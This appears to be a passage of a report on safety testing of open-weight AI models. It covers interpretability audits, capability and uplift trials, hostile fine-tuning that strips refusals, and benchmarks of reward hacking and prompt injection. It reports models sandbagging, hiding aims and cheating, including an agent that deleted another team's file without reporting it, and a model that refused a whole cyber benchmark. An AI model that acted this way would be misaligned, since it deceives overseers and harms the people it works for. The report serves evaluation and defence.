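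A probe can't discover an aim nobody has thought of, because someone has to supply examples of that aim. It may also learn the wrong distinction. If most of the deceptive examples are about money, the probe may detect talk of money instead of deception. The developer can check for this by testing the probe on honest answers about money and deceptive answers about other subjects.

Developers can use an SAE to help decide what to look for, then use a probe to check every conversation for it with little compute. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes detected when a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, was about to misbehave. The activation method that Xiao and Aranguri used to find mislabelled training data in OLMo 2 also didn't need an SAE, and cost about $48.

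Comparing activations before and after training is especially convenient for a company that retrains somebody else's model, since it has both versions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the differences in activations, and the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods did. Running both versions of a 32-billion-parameter model over 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each would cost less than $2. The method may work less well after broad post-training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces.

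### The case for internal evidence

Google DeepMind argues that developers need to see inside a model to work out why it misbehaved, and to study cases in which its written reasoning doesn't match its internal state. An auditor who reads only the answers can easily miss such a mismatch, or fail to notice that a model has recognised a test and is behaving well only until it is over.

Experiments with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, support this argument. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who saw only the models' answers couldn't identify the sandbagging models. A deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one, so asking more questions may not help.

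AuditBench may also overstate how well questioning works against a model that is good at hiding its aims. Some of its models flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary answers, and the agent could spot this just by chatting. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confession. No tool of either kind raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. But the benchmark may also favour internal tools, because its models are narrow fine-tunes, which leave those clear traces.

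Interpretability tools still need good prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal a feature only while it is active, and the SAE tool in AuditBench used activations from 50 generic prompts. None of the internal tools helped the auditing agent detect one model's flattery of Anthropic researchers, possibly because nothing in those prompts triggered it. The agent detected the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

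## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests measure how useful a model would be to someone planning an attack. A model can be very useful in this way and still pass an interpretability audit. The four main kinds of test, from cheapest to most expensive, are question sets, agent tasks, comparisons with human experts, and uplift trials.

### Question sets

A question set shows whether a model has knowledge an attacker would need, such as why a laboratory procedure might have failed. The questions have fixed answers, so a program can mark them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Ai2 used on Olmo 3, is a public example.

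Much of the software is free. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists several open tools. AISI's Inspect runs tests on hosted or downloaded models and includes ready-made cybersecurity tests. EleutherAI's LM Eval Harness gives every model the same inputs through the same code, and Meta's CyberSecEval is a set of cybersecurity tests. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, but it measures whether a model resists dangerous requests, not how much it knows. Vanschoren also cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and warns that many safety benchmarks contain model-written items, which can be unreliable.

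Suppose the example company has its model answer 3,000 questions ten times each, using 1,000 tokens per answer. At an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second, one H100 would finish in about eight hours and cost $33. A week of an engineer's time to set up the test and check the marking would cost $6,000 at $150 an hour. With 3,000 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of less than two points.

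Some test material is restricted. MLCommons keeps part of AILuminate private so that developers can't tune their models to it. Biology questions are also a security risk, because a detailed question about a pathogen and the correct answer could help an attacker. A company with no record in the field may have to convince the owners of such material that it can keep the questions secure, or pay a specialist to write new ones.

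### Agent tasks

An agent task gives the model a goal and a set of tools, and lets it work through many steps. The developer runs the task in a sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to contain any damage. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

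- HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a deliberately planted flaw. It is cheap to set up and run. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. The developer has to set up and coordinate several systems, and each run needs more computing.
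- CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws, so its results are statistically stronger. It also appears to be the most expensive.

Mougan and colleagues rank these burdens but don't estimate their costs. AISI estimates that each run on its simulated network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price, the example company could run 40 tasks ten times each for $476. Labour would cost much more, at $24,000 for an engineer to spend a month installing existing tasks and checking that they work.

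### Comparisons with experts

A model's success rate is easier to interpret if the developer knows how well people do on the same tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, describes a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

Measuring how long people take to complete the test tasks is expensive. METR noted in January 2026 that it had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. If an unmeasured task is estimated to take 16 hours but an expert needs only 8, a model that completes it will look more capable than it is.

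Suppose three experts each spent eight hours per task on all 31 tasks. At $150 an hour, their time would cost $111,600, or 5.6% of the example company's budget. The real cost would probably be higher, because an expert who gives up doesn't provide a completion time. Biology and chemistry tasks also require a laboratory if they test more than written plans.

Human test results don't depend on which model takes the test, so one organisation can pay for them and share them with everyone else. RAND, an American research institute, and METR have philanthropic funding for a similar project. RAND's *Canary* says they plan to develop tests for use before a model's release and share the results.

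### An eight-week trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of the techniques involved. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

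The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

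Other measures suggest the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They interpret this as a modest benefit, although the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

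The participants' experience explains some of the limits. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did not do better in the cell-growing task.

The trial was a large undertaking for a developer of any size. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to $566,000. The organisers also needed a secure laboratory, materials, an ethics board, and staff to collect and assess samples. The models also changed during the study, as GPT-5 came out on day 28.

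### The number of people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed separately expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that each group had only four or five successes, too few to compare reliably. They calculated that a trial with these numbers had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

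A standard formula gives the number of people that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the calculation would be

n = 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436 ≈ 317

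so the trial would need about 634 people, four times as many as took part. At the same attendance and wage, they would cost $2.3 million, more than the example company's whole annual budget. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and which Hong and colleagues used for their main result, would need about 250 people per group.

Smaller effects take far more participants to detect. Detecting a 1.42-fold rise from 6.6% would take about 1,500 people per group. Easier tasks require fewer participants because more people succeed at them. Detecting the difference in the cell-growing task, from 55.3% to 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group. But a trial of cell growing alone wouldn't show whether a novice could complete the rest of the process.

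Adding up these estimates gives the example company the following price list.

| Test | What the estimate covers | Cost | Share of yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 3,000 questions, one engineer for a week | $6,000 | 0.3% |
| Agent tasks | 400 runs, one engineer for a month | $24,500 | 1.2% |
| Comparison with experts | Three people on each of 31 eight-hour tasks | $112,000 | 5.6% |
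| Uplift trial with 153 people | Participants' pay only | $566,000 | 28% |
| Uplift trial with 634 people | Participants' pay only | $2.3 million | 117% |

A small developer could try to apply the trial's result to its own model. A model that scores lower on question sets than the models in the trial probably gives novices no more help than those models did. However, the trial can't rule out that even the models it covered doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because better tools built around a model could make it more useful. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are probably more capable than any model the participants used, so their developers can't rely on this argument.

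### Getting a model's best performance

Any of these tests can understate what a model is able to do. The work of bringing out its full ability is called elicitation, and refusals are the most obvious obstacle. If a model can answer a share c of the questions and refuses a share r at random, its measured score is

score = (1 − r) × c

A model that can answer 70% of the questions but refuses half of them will score 35%. In one extreme case, the non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

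Testing each task only once can also mislead. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Repeated attempts matter more when the user can tell which one worked. Someone trying to break into a computer usually can, but a novice with ten laboratory plans may be unable to tell which is right.

Test results also depend on prompts, tools and time. An agent may fail because the tester gave it no web browser, stopped it too early or wrote unclear instructions. People can also under-use a model. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to examine. The group had received only four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues think more skilled users might have achieved more.

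*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how limited access leads outside testers to miss dangerous capabilities. Testers who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model or examine its activations. Testers may also have little time. For example, AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong.

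The example company has an advantage over those testers because it holds its model's weights. It can switch off every safeguard and fine-tune the model without negotiating with anyone. It also sets its own release date, so it can allow more than a week for testing. But it may not employ anyone who knows how to use this access, and a low score obtained by an inexperienced tester is weak evidence that the model is safe.

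### Testing after hostile fine-tuning

Open-weight models need another round of testing because users can undo their refusal training. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could also optimise these open-weight models directly for harm.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss. The team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with web browser access. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking puzzles in a coding environment. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields.

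OpenAI also sought outside criticism. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the experiments, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. One of these concerned ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. Scores on the other three biology tests had already passed their baselines, so whether OpenAI rated the model "High" could depend heavily on ProtocolQA.

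The example company could afford a simpler version. It could use a single H100 to train low-rank adapters that remove a model's refusals, which would cost $40 if training took ten hours. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides free software for comparing a model's dangerous capabilities before and after someone removes its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with model size. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards intact will therefore tend to underestimate dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

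Training for maximum capability would cost more. Five days on four servers would cost $15,400 at the price of the PPO run described earlier. A specialist would also have to write suitable training tasks, and 100 hours at $150 an hour would add $15,000. The company would then have to guard or delete a model it had deliberately made more dangerous.

The company should run the same tests on the open-weight model it started from. Anyone can already download that model, so the difference in results after both undergo the same hostile training shows what the new release adds. A model retrained to answer customers' questions may add almost nothing, while one retrained to write code could add a good deal to the risk of cyberattacks. But if each developer in a chain adds a little and compares its model only with the one before, the total increase can become large without showing up in any single test.

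It also gives no assurance about the base model, which its original developer may not have tested properly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers designed most existing evaluation practices for closed models, and propose approaches suited to open ones. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none. Some developers may have run other tests, but a company choosing a base model can't rely on undisclosed results.

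A developer with a small budget can easily afford some useful precautions for an open-weight release. Once the example company has set up its question set and agent tasks, repeating both on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would add about $550 in computing costs. Training the model as an attacker would, to maximize its capability, would cost over 50 times as much, mainly because it needs a longer training run and a specialist.

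### How much testing is proportionate

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and the regulator's demands must be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues apply the three legal conditions for proportionality to AI tests. A test must be suitable, meaning that it gives useful information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning that no equally informative test imposes a smaller burden. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its benefit.

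The burden includes staff time, computing and disruption to the developer's business. Mougan and colleagues would weigh it against the developer's size. A $112,000 comparison with experts is a serious expense for the example company but trivial for OpenAI. They would also consider whether a developer caused its own difficulties. A company that schedules its release less than two weeks away, for example, has a weak case for skipping a two-week test.

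The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper that recommends starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails, testing can stop. If the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk, the developer moves on to more realistic tasks until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk. Several of the researchers work at the EU's AI Office, but the paper doesn't represent the office's views.

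Vanschoren proposes a similar system with two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take inexpensive tests of general ability, along with efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a set level of ability and showed no warning signs would normally be exempt from further safety testing. Stronger models, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would also take specific tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

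The exemption would save most small developers a lot of money, but a model's general ability is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. Vanschoren acknowledges that a model can score below the frontier on general tests and still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. Open-weight models can also change after release. A developer may release one as an ordinary chatbot, and someone else may later train it on biology papers, so the first-tier assessment would have covered a very different model from the one in use.

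This objection applies less to the approach that Mougan and colleagues describe, because even the cheap tests in its first tier can target a particular risk. But the approach still depends on good elicitation. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a well-run first tier identifies eight of them and clears 81 of the 90 safe ones. Two of the 83 cleared models are then dangerous, or 2.4%. If the tests identify only four dangerous models because of poor prompting, six of the 87 cleared models are dangerous, or 6.9%. The developers with the least testing experience would be the most likely to rely on the first tier alone.

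A developer's size can also be a poor guide to the risk from its model. Z.ai has fewer resources than Anthropic. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released a few months earlier. A lighter testing burden for Z.ai might be fair to the company, but it wouldn't reduce the harm an attacker could do with GLM-5.2. Mougan and colleagues partly allow for this by treating open availability as an early sign of risk, which can justify more testing.

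Governments don't necessarily test smaller developers' models for dangerous capabilities. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American.

The example company could reasonably start by running the question set and agent tasks on its own model and the base model, with and without refusals. This would cost about $32,000, or 1.6% of its budget. If its model did no better than the base model, the company could stop there with some justification. If its model did clearly better at something dangerous, the next step would be to pay specialists to examine it more closely, and to delay releasing the weights until they had finished.

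## How models from smaller developers behave in independent tests

RAND's review found that most open-weight model families met none of the testing approaches it proposed, so outside tests are often the best evidence of how these models behave. Several groups now run the same safety tests on models from large and small developers. Smaller developers' models usually do worse than the best closed models, but some of the worst results came from models made by Google, xAI and Nvidia.

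### Cheating and hidden instructions

Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the 2025 contest to attack AI agents, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, although many models have results for only some of the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, which occurs when an agent satisfies the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

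Another benchmark measures how often an agent follows hidden instructions within 15 prompt injection attacks. The table combines figures taken directly from the tracker with tracker figures reported in iAfrica and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Test | Model | Developer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
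| Reward hacking | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

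Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst at reward hacking, iAfrica reports.

Lack of money can't explain these results. Google's three models in the reward-hacking test range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a much wider spread than the gap between Google's best result and OpenAI's. Nvidia, which sells most developers their chips, has the worst prompt-injection result in the table. Its Nemotron model was also the easiest of 24 to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Ai2, had a better safety average than several richer companies' models, though Ai2 ran those tests itself.

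These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts, as the results of a red team's search do. If the 15 attacks are independent and equally strong, Nemotron's 94.3% means that about one attack in six works. For Gemini 4 Argon, it is about one in 640. Real attacks vary in strength, so these conversions are rough, but they help in interpreting the tracker's other results. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse measure the chance of a break within a single attempt. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 5.7% on the chemical test, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have a 58% chance of success. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

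### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Two organisations tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and got results that seem to conflict. One of them, the non-profit SaferAI, gave the model offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which concern knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web, whereas SaferAI struggled to finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because of refusals. On these kinds of cyber and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability.

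GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose in one test, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It did so even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, with up to 300 turns per task, it never refused.

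CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request isn't openly malicious, so an attacker may get help by leaving out the motive. But security staff also build such attacks to test their own systems, so a test that counts refusals also needs comparable legitimate requests, like the harmless prompts in XSTest.

GLM-5.2 resisted prompt injection fairly well. CAISI tried 31 public attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded in its final test. When CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones. Its developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so a company far smaller than Google or Nvidia can evidently make a model somewhat resistant to these attacks.

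GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave but did not check accuracy, so detailed but wrong instructions would count against a model as much as correct ones.

The cyber results come from small samples. A model that refused none of ten independent tasks could still have a true refusal rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and one changed answer among the 30 malicious requests would move the score by more than three percentage points. CAISI also tested the models with their safety training intact, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove it, so default behaviour is only part of the risk.

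### Comparisons of American and Chinese models

CAISI's first large comparison, in September 2025, was more political. The Trump administration had ordered it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reports. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* says that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

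The study's design does not fully support that framing. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four American models, so DeepSeek's weaknesses could reflect its country, its smaller resources or its priorities. Including models from smaller American developers would have helped to separate these explanations. Adoption also has little to do with how a model behaves.

CAISI has since published findings that favour Chinese developers, which makes simple bias less likely. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, and later described GLM-5.2 as probably the world's most capable open-weight model at its release. In 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, according to Digital Watch's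 *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These findings mostly concern ability and price, so they provide little evidence about whether safety methods have spread.

### Why the gap is hard to explain

A model from a smaller developer often differs from GPT-6.2 Astra in several ways at once. The model is older and less capable, and its developer has less money, has released the weights, and may be based in another country. A ranking shows the combined effect of these differences.

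Capability can distort the reward-hacking scores in particular. Suppose agents cheat only when they can't complete a task honestly. Then

share of runs with cheating = s × c

where s is the share of tasks on which the agent gets stuck and c is the chance that it cheats once stuck. If a strong agent gets stuck on 5% of tasks and a weak one on 60%, and both cheat half the time when stuck, their scores are 2.5% and 30%. The weak agent looks 12 times worse, although the two are equally willing to cheat.

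Results from Britain's AISI are consistent with this explanation. AISI gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models difficult cyber tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. AISI tested different models from the leaders in Gray Swan's tracker, so the comparison doesn't prove that harder tasks cause more cheating. However, a low score on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hard ones.

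People and judge models can also be unreliable at spotting cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

Open release affects the test conditions as well as the model. In its security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran American closed models with the same filters the public gets, and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own servers without any. Suppose a closed model and an open one each comply with 20% of harmful requests, and the closed model's developer adds a filter that stops 90% of those answers. The tester will measure 2% for the closed model and 20% for the open one, even though their training worked equally well. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between a closed service and a model to host without filters, but it's a poor measure of whether the smaller developer has learned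 to train a model to refuse.

Testers may also be able to see more of an open-weight model's output. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Opus did best. Part of the gap came from written reasoning, which sometimes contained a secret or forbidden content even when the final answer refused or stayed on task. Closed services often hide their models' full reasoning, so outsiders can't check them for the same fault.

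Models can also rank differently depending on whether a test uses single prompts or longer conversations, as *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found when it tested closed models both ways. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) found the largest gaps between the two methods in models such as Meta's Llama, while the results for Google's small Gemma 3 1B were more similar. Meta and Google are both rich American companies that released their models' weights, but the study suggests that their different priorities may explain the results. Meta told developers they were "in the driver seat" on safety, while Google stressed strict safety procedures.

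Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL are both recent open-weight models. Prompt injection succeeded more often against Nemotron, although its developer is American and much richer. Neither wealth nor country can explain that difference, but the models may differ greatly in size and purpose.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the release of the weights because of cybersecurity risk and tried to reduce reward hacking in the model. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 don't reflect either change.

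The example company could avoid many of these problems by testing for reward hacking when it compares its retrained model with the base model. Writing 25 reward-hacking scenarios at a day each would cost $30,000 at $150 an hour, or 1.5% of its budget. Running each scenario five times on both models would add about $300 if each run cost as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs on AISI's simulated network. If the retrained model cheated much more often than the base model, the company's own training would be the likely cause.

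### Who runs and pays for the tests

Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public tests itself, keeps full control of the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also runs private tests for AI laboratories, and its *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. OpenAI and Anthropic models hold the seven best places in its reward hacking ranking.

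Such ties could affect a ranking even without favouritism. A developer that pays Gray Swan for private testing may fix the kinds of weakness Gray Swan looks for, and then do better on its public tests than on other organisations' tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* also advertises safety training for models, so a developer with a bad score can buy training from the company that tested its model.

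The results don't simply follow Gray Swan's business interests, though. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but Nvidia's Nemotron did worst on prompt injection. Google's models did best on that test, although Google isn't among the three customers named above.

Some of the testers also work together. A paper on prompt injection by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) draws on a public contest and has co-authors from Gray Swan, CAISI, AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. So when Gray Swan and CAISI agree about a model's resistance to such attacks, their results may rest on shared assumptions about which attacks matter. The paper has no co-authors from Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, so those companies had less chance to influence the tests or learn from them early.

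Tests by groups with different backers provide a partial check on bias. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by Fudan University in Shanghai, covers both American and Chinese models. If a Chinese university and an American agency found the same weakness in a model, national interest would be unlikely to explain the finding.

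## Inability or unwillingness

Weak results in independent tests don't show whether a developer is unable or unwilling to do better safety work. Free tools and grants would help a company that lacks money or skill, but they would do little for one that has both and isn't interested. That company may respond only to laws or pressure from customers.

### Four explanations and their predictions

A developer that is unable to do more would do so if it had more money, chips or skilled staff. It will probably adopt the safety measures that take few resources and skip those that take many. An unwilling developer has the resources but prefers to use them elsewhere, so it will probably skip even the less demanding measures unless a law or a customer requires them.

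A developer that doubts a risk can seem unwilling to address it. If it doesn't think its models could cause a catastrophe, it would probably skip tests for biological weapons whatever they cost, but still work on everyday harms such as leaks of personal data. Another developer may accept the risk but think that safety is the job of the deployer, the business that offers the model to users. That developer would probably give its customers tools and warnings but leave the controls to them.

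One rule covers all four. A developer takes a safety measure if

b > c and c ≤ M

where b is the benefit it expects for itself, c is the cost and M is the money it has. Lack of means is the case in which c is larger than M. The other three explanations all make b small, because the developer cares little about harm to others, thinks the harm unlikely, or expects somebody else to prevent it.

Whether a developer takes cheap safety measures is the best evidence for telling lack of means from unwillingness. Suppose 80% of willing but poor developers would publish a safety policy, and 20% of unwilling ones would (both numbers are invented). If the two explanations start out equally likely, a missing policy raises the probability of unwillingness from 50% to 80%. A missing uplift trial hardly changes it, because almost no developer of either kind would run one. If a second cheap measure had the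 same rates and were independent of the first, its absence would raise the probability to 94%. But such measures often aren't independent, because a company that dislikes publicity may skip both for that reason.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on safety. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then assessed the evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They gave each company a letter grade for each domain and could weigh the indicators within it as they saw fit. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers from 0 to 4.3 and averaged them.

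| Company | Grade | Score | Published safety framework | Answered the survey | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No | 4 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | No | 0 |
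| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | No | 0 |

The last column counts only technical research relevant to extreme risks. A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds.

The letters exaggerate some differences. xAI's score is only 0.05 points short of a D−, and is closer to Alibaba Cloud's than to Mistral's.

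The experts applied the same standards to every company regardless of size, so a low grade by itself fits all four explanations. Grades also depend heavily on what a company discloses, so a company that tested its models thoroughly and published nothing would still do badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it had to take companies' official reports as true.

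Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Several of its experts, including the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, share that concern. This probably lowered the grades overall, since no company got more than a C+, but it seems to have affected the ranking less. Leaving out existential safety, the domain most tied to the institute's views, and averaging the other five letter grades changes only the places of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores were almost equal. The experts' outlook may also have influenced the grades they gave in the other domains.

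### Cheap measures

Answering the survey is one of the cheapest ways for a company to improve its grade. If it took one employee a week, it would cost $6,000 at $150 an hour. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer. xAI's failure to answer most strongly suggests unwillingness, because the company had answered earlier editions and so evidently had someone who could do it.

Safety frameworks cost more, but small companies have written them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. They include Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells models to businesses; Naver, a South Korean internet company; Magic, an American coding start-up; and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. METR checked each framework for nine elements, such as capability thresholds (levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards)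 and conditions for halting development.

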